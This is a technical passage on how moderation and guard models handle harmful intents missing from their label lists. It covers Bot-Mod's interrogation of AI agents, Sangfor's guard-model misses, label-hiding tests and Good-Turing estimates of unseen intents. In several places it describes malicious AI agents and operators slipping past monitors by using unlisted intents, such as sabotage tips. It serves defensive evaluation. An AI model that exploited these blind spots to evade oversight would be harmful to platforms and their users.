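Bot-Mod's most common error is labeling a malicious agent as organic. It did this for 42% of malicious test agents in new communities, compared with 33% in familiar ones. The mislabeled agents were most often narrative pushers and elicitors, whose posts are on topic by design. Bot-Mod would probably also label an agent with an unlisted intent as organic if its posts stayed on topic.

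A moderation method can flag a spam agent as malicious without labelling it as spam. Bot-Mod labelled 30% of spam agents as spam in familiar communities and 21% in new ones, and it mostly mistook the rest for organic contribution or subtle promotion. The other methods flagged roughly half of the spam agents as malicious, but none labelled more than 7% of them as spam. A platform using one of those methods would stop many spammers but record very few of them as spam.

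Only 6 of the 378 training items were spam, which may help explain the result for the one alternative trained on them. This shortage cannot explain the results for the prompted language models, which used no training examples. Those models also had "spam" among their options, so listing a label does not ensure that a classifier will use it. Al-Lawati and colleagues point to the spam agents' instruction to sound helpful, which led them to write posts that read as organic.

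### Field evidence from Sangfor

The Sangfor study measures how a guard model handles kinds of harm its training did not cover. Sangfor deployed the model on 30 March 2026. It is small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. For each request or exchange, it first labels the text harmful or harmless, then adds a broad category and a justification.

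Between April and June, 15 threats required an update, and Ming and colleagues selected six for the study. Three were familiar harms in a new form, such as requests rewritten in classical Chinese. The other three were new content:

- **Territorial-sovereignty misinformation:** one question asks about hot pot while assuming that the Chinese city of Chongqing belongs to South Korea.
- **Physical-harm misinformation:** one message advises turning on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas.
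- **Gambling facilitation:** one request asks which betting system is more "scientific" for a dice game.

The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The Sangfor scores are for the model before the company retrained it on these categories. The last row is a reference point calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

| Guard model | Territorial sovereignty | Physical harm | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
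| Sangfor, March 2026 (1.7B) | 21.56 | 60.96 | 52.42 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 27.05 | 33.76 | 50.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 14.33 | 45.79 | 46.91 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 21.24 | 55.37 | 63.23 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.88 | 66.67 | 28.78 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.00 | 15.82 | 7.02 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.10 | 63.83 | 8.58 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 0.68 | 62.36 | 74.21 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10.60 | 88.79 | 84.24 |
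| Flagging every item | 69 | 82 | 64 |

Only three of the 27 model scores beat the score from flagging everything, and all three belong to YuFeng-XGuard. Flagging everything scores well here because between 47% and 70% of the items in each set are harmful. On gambling, a new harm, the Sangfor model's general verdict caught 152 of 357 harmful requests (42.58%) and wrongly flagged 71 of 399 harmless ones (17.79%).

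Standard tests gave little indication of this, since the same model scored between 77 and 94 on six public safety benchmarks. Ming and colleagues also trained a larger, 8-billion-parameter model on the same original data. It scored 20.32, 58.57 and 47.51 on the three categories, slightly below the smaller model each time.

In one case, unfamiliar form produced the opposite error. When requests asked an AI system to play a role, the March model caught 97.38% of the harmful ones but flagged 66.87% of the harmless ones (430 of 643). In one harmless example, the user asks for a speech by a Roman fire chief directing an evacuation. Ming and colleagues publish both error rates only for gambling and role-play, so this contrast between content and form is suggestive at most.

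None of these figures is a rate for ordinary traffic. Sangfor studied these threats because they had got past its model. Ming and colleagues say that the test sets contain harmful cases the model let through, harmless cases it wrongly flagged, and some harmless cases that staff wrote. The March model caught too many role-play attacks for that description to be exact, but the selection clearly favours difficult items. The physical-harm set is also small, with 128 harmful items and 56 harmless ones.

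Language explains part of the gap between models. Ming and colleagues note that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard focus on English and handle mixed Chinese and English traffic poorly. The scores also cover only the harmful-or-harmless verdict, so they don't show which wrong category the Sangfor model gave to the requests it flagged.

### Unlisted under which policy?

Ming and colleagues describe the low scores of the other guard models as real blind spots. That is fair for physical harm, since almost any operator would want to block advice that could cause a gas explosion, but it goes too far for territorial sovereignty. Sangfor's ten harm categories follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where it operates, and include subversion of state power and damage to the nation's reputation. The researchers ran every other model with its own official prompt, so each applied its developer's policy.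 If the developers never wanted their model to flag a mistaken premise about Chongqing, it made no error by passing the hot pot question.

Piao and colleagues showed this dependence by having people label the same 62 pairs of images under five policies, from very permissive to very strict. The share of images labeled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. A picture of a couple embracing, which most people would consider harmless, is unsafe under the strictest policy. A model fine-tuned only on the most permissive policy labeled every image safe and scored zero under the other four.

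Some newer guard models accept a policy as an input. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default list of more than 80 specific risks, but an operator can narrow it, expand it or add rules while the model is in use. If one customer listed gambling and another left it out, a gambling request would have an unlisted intent only for the second customer. Adding a rule avoids retraining, but somebody still has to think of the harm first.

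A policy can also cover a harm that the model has barely learned to recognize. Sangfor's three "new" categories all fell within its ten existing ones, and its national-security category already mentioned violations of territorial sovereignty, but the model had not been trained on cases like these. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tests guard models on categories taken from platforms' official policies, finds that the standard deviation of F1 across categories is typically more than 10 points. Anyone evaluating a system should therefore check separately whether the policy covers a harm and whether the training data does.

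### A movement that no rule covered

Facebook's handling of Stop the Steal, the campaign to discredit the 2020 US presidential election, is an unusually well-documented case of harm that fitted no existing rule. In April 2021, BuzzFeed News published the full text of an internal Facebook report on it. Facebook said the people who wrote the report had not intended to circulate it company-wide as a final document.

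The first Stop the Steal group appeared on election night. Facebook disabled it because its comments contained high levels of hate and incitement to violence, but new groups quickly replaced it. Moderators judged each group or page separately and could remove one only after it crossed a threshold for violations. They could not act on most individual posts and comments because these tended not to break any rules.

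Facebook had rules against fake accounts, hate speech and dangerous organisations. But most of the groups' administrators were authentic users, and the report concedes that the company had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm". The harm came from the movement as a whole. A few people drove much of its growth, with 0.3% of inviters sending 30% of the invitations. Acting on that pattern risked penalising legitimate political campaigns, which also recruit heavily. On election night, Facebook's staff could not tell whether they were seeing a coordinated attack or frightened people exercising free speech.

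Platforms don't always need a new rule. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue finds that platform rules already cover many of the separate harms that nihilistic networks cause, and it blames fragmented enforcement. Facebook's enforcement was fragmented too. It gave Stop the Steal and a related campaign, Storm the Capitol, different policy designations, so moderators could not add up an offender's strikes across the two. Its enforcement teams also labelled cases inconsistently, which later made it hard to identify repeat offenders or trace how the movement had evolved.

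## Measuring how a system handles missing labels

Sangfor learned about the gaps in its guard model mostly from customers, after harmful requests had got through. Developers can look for such gaps before release with a label-hiding test, in which they remove one of the system's labels and run the items that belonged to it. Because they know each item's original label, they can see how the system handles a known intent that no longer has a label.

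### How to run a label-hiding test

1. Pick one label and remove it from the prompt, the training data, and any data that sets calibration constants or thresholds.
2. Refit the system on the items that remain.
3. Run the test items that carried the hidden label, along with harmless items and items whose labels are still on the list.
4. For each item, record the verdict, the label and the system's confidence.
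5. Put the label back and repeat the test with the next one.

Removing the label only from the prompt is not enough. If the developers chose a threshold partly because it caught agents seeking passwords, the test will overstate how well the system handles those agents without a label.

The results need a comparison run on the same items with the full list of labels. If a system catches 50% of the hidden items without their label and 55% with it, the missing label has little effect and the items are hard to catch either way.

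Both runs should also have the same false-positive rate. Otherwise, a developer could blame the missing label for a drop in recall caused by an effectively stricter threshold. Bot-Mod flags an agent when the four malicious intents together reach 50%, and hiding one of them shrinks that total. For example, Bot-Mod flags an agent with 45% on organic contribution, 20% on elicitation and 35% on the other three intents, because the malicious total is 55%. Without elicitation, the rest rescales to 56% organic and 44% malicious, and the agent passes. The same shift makes harmless agents less likely to be flagged, so recall and false positives fall together. The effect can be large. When Al-Lawati and colleagues adjusted Bot-Mod's threshold to lower its false-positive rate from 9.1% to 5.5%, recall fell from 67.2% to 60.1%.

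Labels also overlap. If a test hides "weapons" from a list that still includes "violent crime", many of the weapons items will still have a reasonable label. People should therefore relabel a sample of those items using the shortened list. Only the items that people find no fitting label for show how the system treats an unlisted intent.

### A version for Bot-Mod

To hide elicitation from Bot-Mod, a tester would remove it from the five labels in the moderator's first prompt and delete the persona whose goal is to obtain secrets. The tester would then drop the 48 elicitation items from the training set and refit the temperature T, the weight β and the stopping level. The tester would also need to recalculate the other personas' base rates, because each is an average over answers from all the training agents, including the elicitors.

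The table shows how much data Al-Lawati and colleagues have for each malicious intent. They gave every test persona to three language models, and each model wrote a post and a comment, so six test items share each persona.

| Hidden intent | Training items to drop | Test items, familiar communities | Test items, new communities | Personas behind them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle promotion | 42 | 246 | 252 | 41 and 42 |
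| Narrative pushing | 42 | 174 | 246 | 29 and 41 |
| Elicitation | 48 | 192 | 210 | 32 and 35 |
| Spam | 6 | 210 | 288 | 35 and 48 |

Having only 41 personas, with six items each, limits the precision of the results. If Bot-Mod flagged half of the 246 items, the 95% margin of error would be between about 6 and 15 percentage points. The lower figure assumes that all the items are independent, and the higher one assumes that the six items from each persona always get the same verdict, which would leave only 41 independent results.

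The test would take little computation because Bot-Mod's questions do not depend on its list of intents. A tester can reuse the saved answers, leave out one persona's scores and rerun only the first prompt. The exceptions are the roughly one in ten interrogations that stopped early, since a shorter list might have kept them going and there are no saved answers to the questions that would have followed.

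It is hard to predict which hidden label would harm Bot-Mod's performance most. In the published tests, answers from spam agents moved the posterior towards the true intent more than any others did, while answers from elicitors moved it very little, and slightly the wrong way in new communities. Hiding spam might therefore do more damage than hiding elicitation. The tester should check whether agents whose label is hidden move to another malicious label, which still gets them flagged, or to organic contribution, which lets them through. The tester should also count how many reach the 98% level under a wrong label.

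One of the three models playing the agents is Qwen3-8B, which is also the moderator, so the results should be reported separately for each agent model. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran into a related problem in *BELLS-O*, a comparison of 33 moderation systems. In their first run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful items, well ahead of the other systems, but another Mistral model had written the synthetic items. After they paraphrased those items, its score dropped to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

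Hiding labels can't show how Bot-Mod handles harmless unlisted intents, because organic contribution is its only benign label. With that label hidden, every agent would count as malicious. A tester would have to write new benign personas, such as a university's agent that posts questions to study the replies, and count how many Bot-Mod flags.

### What Bot-Mod's published tests measure

Al-Lawati and colleagues report two tests of how well Bot-Mod generalises, and neither hides a label.

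Bot-Mod's "out-of-distribution" test uses the same five intents in six communities that were not used for calibration, including art, philosophy, politics and travel. Bot-Mod's combined score falls from 0.736 to 0.684, while that of a BERT classifier, a small language model trained on the same data, falls from 0.591 to 0.519. This is useful evidence that a change of subject affects interrogation less than text classification, but every agent in the test still has an intent on the list.

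The other test uses the simulated LinkedIn conversations, on which Bot-Mod's verdict has an F1 of 0.867. Al-Lawati and colleagues conclude that the verdict generalises to behaviour absent from the training data. But these attackers seek information, so the elicitation persona largely covers them.

The score is also higher than the 0.751 that Bot-Mod's verdict gets in its own familiar communities, where elicitation is the hardest intent to recognise. These attackers may be easier to spot than Moltbook's elicitors. A different proportion of malicious agents could also raise the F1. The published results give only the verdict for this set, so they don't show how many attackers Bot-Mod labelled as elicitors. Rerunning the conversations with elicitation hidden would test how Bot-Mod handles an unlisted intent on data that its developers did not write.

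Bot-Mod's handling of spam comes closer to a label-hiding test, though by accident. When the researchers generated personas, a language model checked that each one suited its community, and it rejected most of the spammers because spam by definition doesn't suit a community. The researchers later generated more spam agents without that check but added them only to the test sets, so the calibration constants were set using almost no spam. But spam stayed in the prompt and kept its own persona, so Bot-Mod could always choose the right answer.

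### Tests that remove the right answer

Outside moderation, researchers have run simple versions of the test on general-purpose language models. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) used 1,000 customer messages to a bank, each with one of 77 intents. With all 77 on the list, GPT-4 chose correctly 69% of the time. The researchers then deleted the correct intent for each message and tried three prompts:

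- With "none-of-them" among the options, GPT-4 chose it for 1.8% of messages.
- With an instruction to answer "none-of-them" if nothing was correct, it did so for 6.2%.
- With no hint at all, it recognised the problem in 1.6% of cases, according to people who read its replies.

Some of these failures are debatable, because the 77 banking intents include close neighbours and the next-best label may describe the message fairly. Overlap is less able to explain failures in the same study's reading-comprehension test, where each question has four distinct answers. GPT-4 got 99% right when the correct answer was present. When it was missing, GPT-4 noticed in about 80% of cases with either hint in the prompt and 41% with no hint. People noticed in 93% to 97% of cases under all three prompts. Since prompt wording alone can roughly halve the result, a label-hiding test should use the deployed system's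 exact prompt.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports a similar weakness. When "None of the above" replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o failed to choose it in more than 31% of cases. Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, no model scored above 48.5%.

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the test to safety categories. They took several sets of harmful text and images, each with its own list of categories, and removed half of each list at random. A model then had to decide whether an item fitted one of the remaining categories or none of them. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for four public test sets.

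| Model | Aegis 2.0 (text) | OpenAI Moderation (text) | BeaverTails-V (text with images) | LlavaGuard (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.79 | 27.52 | 43.16 | 19.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.66 | 33.88 | 51.07 | 57.14 |
| ProGuard-3B | 55.43 | 39.18 | 45.86 | 53.19 |
| ProGuard-7B | 63.62 | 67.92 | 63.14 | 66.87 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini to force-fitting, in which the models tend to push an item into a category that is still on the list. Both models were better than ProGuard-7B at picking the right category on Aegis 2.0. Gemini was correct 63% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 58%, compared with 49% for ProGuard-7B. Being good at choosing from a list evidently doesn't make a model good at noticing that the list is incomplete. ProGuard had an advantage at noticing this because its training included lists with categories missing.

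Even ProGuard-7B's scores are less impressive than they look. If half the items lie outside the shortened list and the F1 is for recognising those items, a model that always answered "outside" would score 66.67. ProGuard-7B barely beats that on two of the four test sets and falls short on the other two. Anyone reporting F1 on this task should therefore also report the always-outside score.

Every item in this test was already known to be unsafe, but a deployed system must detect harm before it can check whether the harm has a label. Sangfor's guard model caught 43% of harmful gambling requests before retraining, so even with perfect recognition of missing categories, it would have reported at most 43% of those requests as a new kind of harm. The test also contains no harmless items, so it can't measure how often a model would wrongly report harmless content as a new kind of harm.

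Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini are old models by late 2026 standards, and there seems to be no published rerun on current ones. The low scores are a reason to run the test, but they can't be used to predict how a newer model will do.

### Adapting to a new label is a different skill

Some guard models accept a description of the harm to look for, and their developers test them on unfamiliar categories. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model that answers a yes-or-no question about a piece of content, such as whether it promotes violence. Its developers wrote a separate list of 52 narrow categories for evaluation, and the model reached an F1 of 91.3. Some test items are harmful in a different way from the one in the question, so the correct answer is "no".

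This is a demanding test of whether a model can apply a label it has just read. But each question names a harm that someone has already thought of. If no question covers sabotage, a model can correctly answer "no" to all of them and still let a saboteur through.

A new category list also affects flagging and labelling differently. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) reports that existing guard models do substantially worse at naming categories when they have to use a customised taxonomy without further training. A label-hiding test should therefore report two separate results, the share of items with hidden labels that were flagged and the labels they received. A combined score can't show whether a system flagged a new harm under the wrong label or missed it.

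### A guard model that never saw the topic

The most encouraging result comes from LEG, a small guard model that Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained to sort prompts into safe and unsafe in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They then picked four topics at random, deleted every training example about them and retrained the model. The experiment removed topics but kept both output labels, so it measures whether a safe-or-unsafe verdict extends to a harm missing from the training data.

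| Topic | Score with the topic in training | Score with the topic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Three topics barely changed. Violence even improved, which suggests that differences of a point or so are noise. Only copyright fell sharply.

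Islam and Surdeanu label these figures F1 in their table but call the 62.2 an accuracy in the text. If the copyright prompts were all unsafe, an accuracy of 62.2 means the model caught 62.2% of them, while an F1 of 62.2 means it caught only about 45%, down from 77% when copyright was in the training data. On either reading, the model caught most of the items from the other three topics.

Performance on copyright probably suffered because a request to copy a protected text contains few alarming words. LEG also marks the words that justify its verdict, and its scores on that task give some support to this explanation. Even with copyright in the training data, its F1 for marking the right words was 48 on that topic, compared with 68 to 77 on the other three.

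### Why LEG did better than guard models in production

In tests by Ming and colleagues at Sangfor, most guard models did worse on new harms than a rule that flags everything. This seems to contradict the LEG result, but several differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy.

LEG's withheld topics were closely related to topics in the training data. For example, "disseminating false or misleading information" was withheld, but "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation" was kept. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the two were probably similar in style. Sangfor's new harms had no closely related topics in training, and Ming and colleagues describe them as ordinary in wording but far from the training data in meaning. In that respect they resemble copyright, the topic on which LEG did worst.

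Differences in how the cases were selected widen the gap. Islam and Surdeanu chose topics at random, so their results show what happens with a typical missing topic. Sangfor's work covers the missing topics that cause trouble, because it chose threats that had already got past its model.

Benchmarks also tend to leave out difficult items. Waibl and colleagues restricted their content-moderation set to clearly harmful or clearly harmless requests in 11 categories, with no traffic from real deployments. The leading system on harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in a strict mode, caught 94.9% of them with no false alarms. In Sangfor's tests, Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 of 21 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty and 63 on gambling. The settings and languages differed, but a buyer who saw only Waibl and colleagues' result would expect much better performance than Sangfor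 found.

An unfamiliar kind of input can be even harder for guard models than an unfamiliar topic. *HINTBench* (2026) tests them on trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, in which things go wrong without anyone attacking the agent. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma recognised between 0.25% and 10.5% of the unsafe trajectories, while passing at least 91% of the safe ones. These models were trained mainly on prompts and replies, whereas LEG's withheld topics were presented as short prompts like those it had trained on.

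Someone building a moderation system can best read LEG's result as a guide to new harms that resemble old ones. Hiding one label at a time creates the same easy condition, because closely related labels stay on the list. Hiding a whole group of related labels is a harder and probably more realistic test.

### Measures for systems that output a score

Some systems score each item by how unfamiliar it looks, and people choose a cutoff later. Researchers can evaluate these scores with a label-hiding test, in which items whose label is hidden should score higher than items whose label is still listed. They commonly use two measures of how well the scores separate the two groups.

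AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen unlisted item scores higher than a randomly chosen listed one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 when every unlisted item scores higher than every listed one, and about 0.5 when scores are unrelated to whether an item is listed. This probability equals the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold.

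Suppose three unlisted items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four listed items score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first unlisted item scores higher than all four listed items, the second scores higher than three, and the third scores higher than two. The unlisted item therefore scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall uses a single threshold. The tester lowers the threshold until the system catches 95% of the unlisted items, then calculates the share of listed items that it wrongly rejects. The example has only three unlisted items, so the system has to catch all of them, which requires a threshold of 0.4. Two of the four listed items score above 0.4, so the rate is 50%.

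Some papers reverse the second measure, setting the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the *listed* items and then reporting the share of unlisted items it also accepts. The two versions can give very different numbers for the same scores, so a reader comparing papers has to check which one each uses. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because swapping both the classes and the direction of the score leaves it unchanged.

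Neither measure depends on how common unlisted items are, so both are easier to compare across test sets but are a poor guide to reviewers' workload. If 100 of 10,000 items have an unlisted intent, a system with a 20% false-positive rate at 95% recall would catch 95 of them but also wrongly flag 1,980 of the 9,900 listed items. Reviewers would have to read 2,075 items to find those 95, which is fewer than one in twenty.

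### Auditing live traffic

A label-hiding test can only hide intents already in the taxonomy. To find out how much the taxonomy misses on a real platform, people have to review real items without consulting it.

In such an audit, the platform draws items at random from all its traffic, including items that the system passed. Auditors write down in their own words what each poster seems to be trying to do. Someone then matches these descriptions to the taxonomy and counts the ones that fit no label. If auditors saw the labels first, they would probably choose the nearest one, as the classifier does.

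Al-Lawati and colleagues already have part of what this requires. While building their taxonomy, they had a language model read each account's history and guess, in two or three sentences, the instructions behind each group of posts. The prompt restricted the intent type to five general words, such as "persuade" and "deceive", but the guessed instructions were free text. Running that step on a new random sample would produce descriptions that people could check against the current labels.

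Suppose an audit finds 2,000 malicious items, and 60 of them have intents that no label describes. The taxonomy then lacks a label for about 3% of malicious items. This figure covers only the intents found in the audit, and others may be too rare to have appeared.

### Estimating what the audit did not find

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) uses an urn of coloured balls to explain the problem. Someone draws balls, putting each one back, and then estimates the chance that the next ball will be a colour they haven't seen. The obvious method sets each colour's probability to its share of the draws so far, which leaves zero for unseen colours. A closed classifier makes the same mistake by giving no probability to intents that have no label.

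I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a better method while working on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Their estimate uses only the types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next item is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of items

If 14 intents each appear once among the 2,000 malicious items, the estimate is 14 ÷ 2,000, or 0.7%. Even if the platform added a label for every intent in the audit, about 7 in every 1,000 further malicious items would have an intent absent from it.

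If we set aside each of the 2,000 items in turn, 14 have an intent that appears in none of the other 1,999. Only these 14 would have been a surprise given the rest.

The algebra agrees. Let pᵢ be the share of malicious items with intent i, and n the number of items in the audit. The audit misses intent i with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected share of items with unseen intents is:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

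The expected number of intents seen exactly once is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only in the exponent, so on average the estimate is too high by at most 1/n, which is 0.05 percentage points here.

If a tenth of the traffic is malicious, auditors have to read about 20,000 items to find 2,000 malicious ones. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version of the estimate for this situation, which divides the number of "interesting" types seen once by the total number of items drawn. With 14 malicious intents seen once among 20,000 items, about 0.07% of all further items would have a new malicious intent, which is equivalent to 0.7% of the malicious items.

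The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. For 2,000 items, that means a typical error of about 1.75 percentage points, more than twice the estimate. The worst case requires a population with very many rare types. With only 14 intents seen once, an error of a few tenths of a point is more likely. But very small estimates can still be wrong by a large factor. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that the ratio of the estimate to the true value may not approach 1, however large the sample grows.

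The count of 14 also depends on how the auditors describe and group intents. If two of them describe the same purpose in different words and nobody merges the descriptions, one intent seen twice is counted as two intents seen once each, and the estimate rises. If they group different purposes together, the estimate falls.

### When the audit finds nothing

Sometimes an audit turns up no unlisted intents at all. This doesn't show that there are none, but it does limit how common they can be. If a share p of items has an unlisted intent, the chance that n random items include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

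(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 items, the 95% upper bound is about 0.1%, so a network with 4 million posts could still have up to 4,000 with an unlisted intent. The strict Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on 300 harmless requests, but by the same rule its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1%.

The bound assumes that auditors recognise an unlisted intent whenever they see one. If they recognise only 60% of them, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. Even 60% may be optimistic on a network like Moltbook, where agents conceal their aims and only the operator can see their instructions.

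It also assumes that the items are independent. One operator may run hundreds of agents with the same instructions, so 3,000 posts could represent far fewer separate decisions. Sampling one item per operator would help where the platform can tell operators apart.

### Adversaries who change their behaviour

Both estimates assume that future items come from the same population as the audited ones. That may be roughly true of ordinary posters over a few weeks, but an adversary can change the population after the audit.

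Suppose a platform audits 3,000 items in March, finds no sabotage and reports an upper bound of 0.1% on sabotage's share of traffic. In April, an operator notices that the moderation system has no response to destructive setup tips and instructs 500 agents to post them. Sabotage could now make up 2% of traffic. The bound was correct for March but did not apply to April, and auditing 30,000 items in March would not have changed that.

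The Good-Turing estimate fails in the same way. It infers the rate of new intents from the number of rare ones, which works when new intents turn up by chance, but not when operators pick an intent because the system doesn't recognise it. An evasion that works also attracts imitators, so an intent can go from unseen to common without ever being rare in an audit.

Regular audits at least reveal such changes. A platform can measure what share of one month's malicious items have an intent not found in any earlier month. If that share is well above the Good-Turing estimate from the earlier months, the population is changing, and the platform should audit more often. The comparison still comes a month late, and in the meantime the system has to handle each item whose intent has no label.

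## Adding a "none of these" answer

A classifier can report that no label fits only if its designers give it a way to do so. Bot-Mod, which divides probability among five hypotheses, would need a sixth. A language model that picks from a list needs an extra option in its prompt, and human annotators need an extra box on their form. These options are easy to add, but getting a system or a person to use them correctly is harder.

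### What would an agent with an unspecified intent say?

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony described scientists as weighing only the hypotheses that somebody has seriously proposed, and adding more as people think of them. To cover everything else, Shimony introduced the catch-all hypothesis that all the proposed ones are false. For Bot-Mod, the catch-all would be that the agent has none of the five listed intents.

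Bayes' rule requires a prior and a likelihood for each hypothesis. A platform can estimate the prior for "none of these" by auditing live traffic. If auditors find that about 2% of agents have an unlisted intent, 0.02 is a sensible starting value.

The likelihood is the difficult part. Bot-Mod can estimate how probable an answer is from an agent that wants passwords, because a language model can play that role. No model can play "something else". An agent that sabotages others, one that runs up their bills and one that studies them for a university would all answer the same question differently. In principle, the catch-all's likelihood is an average over every unlisted intent u:

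P(answer | none) = Σ P(answer | u) × P(u | none)

Computing this average requires a list of the missing intents and their frequencies, and anyone who had that list could add the intents to the taxonomy instead.

The same problem came up in a project that assesses whether AI systems are conscious by weighing evidence under a list of competing views. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), the researchers consider reserving some probability for an unknown view, but find it unclear how much it should get or what it would predict. They instead warn readers that the results reflect only the views on the list. They also expect the more general views to cover many of the missing ones. Broad intent labels would similarly help Bot-Mod cover missing intents, but they would give a moderator less information.

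Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, give the catch-all a set of probability assignments so that they don't have to choose a single likelihood. When someone proposes a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keep the probability ratios among the older hypotheses the same. If Bot-Mod's developers added a sabotage label this way, its probability would come out of the catch-all, and the odds of promotion against elicitation would not change.

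*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the proposal loses ordinary Bayesian learning's guarantee that the learner's beliefs will eventually merge with the true hypothesis if that hypothesis is available. The paper offers a revised method that keeps a version of the guarantee. A moderator with three answers per agent needs a usable number for the catch-all now more than a guarantee about the long run.

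Another approach is to start with a list so large that nothing is missing. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses a class that contains every reasonable hypothesis and gives each hypothesis H a prior of 2 to the power −K(H), where K(H) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes H. A hypothesis that merely memorises the data needs a long program, so its prior is tiny. This solves the problem formally, but no algorithm can compute K(H) for every hypothesis, so a moderation system can't use it directly.

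A more practical idea comes from physics. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) estimates how much confidence a proposed theory of particle physics deserves. For each piece of evidence that the theory or its main relative could explain, the model adds the hypothesis that some other viable theory explains it. This hypothesis accounts for the evidence by definition, so only its prior has to be chosen. Bot-Mod could likewise include a catch-all hypothesis that some unlisted intent explains the agent's answer about as well as usual, which corresponds to a fit score of zero. The drawback is that this score stays the same whatever the agent says, so no answer can count against the catch-all directly.

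### Three substitutes for the missing likelihood

Bot-Mod's designers could add a neutral persona as the catch-all by opening a sixth scoring session and telling the moderator model to act as a community member, without giving it a goal. But this instruction is close to the organic contribution persona, so the tool-call agent's answers would probably fit both about equally badly, and the catch-all would gain little.

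Another option is a background model, which would score each answer without any persona to measure how predictable the wording is in general. Bot-Mod's base rates are averages over training answers, so they can't adjust for an individual answer whose subject makes it hard to predict. A background model can, because an answer full of chemical names would be hard for it to predict too. It would need its own base rate to make its scores comparable with those of the personas.

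The simplest substitute is to give "none of these" the same fit score for every answer. This needs no extra session, and its effect is easy to calculate.

### The tool-call agent with a sixth hypothesis

In the earlier example, an agent tried to make others waste money on tool calls. After two answers, Bot-Mod assigned a probability of 0.992 to organic contribution and passed the agent. Suppose we give the catch-all a prior of 0.02, scale the priors of the five listed intents to 98% of their former values, and fix the catch-all's fit score at −0.10.

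| Hypothesis | Prior | After one answer | After two answers | After three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic contribution | 0.588 | 0.825 | 0.572 | 0.225 |
| The four malicious intents together | 0.392 | 0.044 | 0.005 | under 0.001 |
| None of these | 0.020 | 0.131 | 0.423 | 0.775 |

Each answer multiplies the weight of organic contribution by 0.046, as before, and the weight of the catch-all by exp(15.4 × −0.10), or 0.214. The ratio of the catch-all's weight to that of organic contribution therefore grows by a factor of about 4.7 with every answer.

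The probability of organic contribution no longer reaches 98%, so Bot-Mod asks its third question, the claim about a hidden goal. The verdict also needs a new rule. After three answers, the total probability of the malicious intents is close to zero, so the existing rule would still pass the agent even though "none of these" has a probability of 0.775.

The catch-all also corrects the result in the version of the example where elicitation scores −0.20 and organic contribution −0.30. Without it, Bot-Mod flagged the agent for elicitation with a malicious total of 0.94. With it, "none of these" ends at 0.95 and elicitation at 0.05.

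Adding the catch-all barely affects an agent that one persona explains well. If organic contribution scores zero and everything else stays the same, its probability after the first answer is 0.990 and the catch-all's is 0.007. Bot-Mod then stops and correctly passes the agent.

This calculation is only an illustration, because Bot-Mod has no catch-all and Al-Lawati and colleagues report no test of one. The result depends heavily on the chosen score. With a fixed score of −0.05 instead of −0.10, the catch-all would reach 0.97 after three answers, and with −0.15 it would reach only 0.25. The prior matters less, since halving it to 0.01 would still leave the catch-all at 0.63. Designers would therefore need to choose the score using agents whose true label they had hidden, then check it on other agents.

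### Why a fixed score acts as a threshold

Let c be the catch-all's prior and s its fixed score. Let p be the prior of a listed intent and f its average fit score over n answers. The odds of the catch-all over that intent are then:

log(posterior odds) = log(c ÷ p) + βn(s − f)

The first term stays the same, while the second grows with the number of answers. Over many answers, the catch-all beats any listed intent whose average fit is below s. A catch-all with a fixed score of −0.10 therefore ends up rejecting all five intents if none reaches an average fit of −0.10.

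With only a few answers, the priors move this threshold. Setting the log odds to zero gives the average fit below which the catch-all overtakes an intent:

f = s + log(c ÷ p) ÷ (βn)

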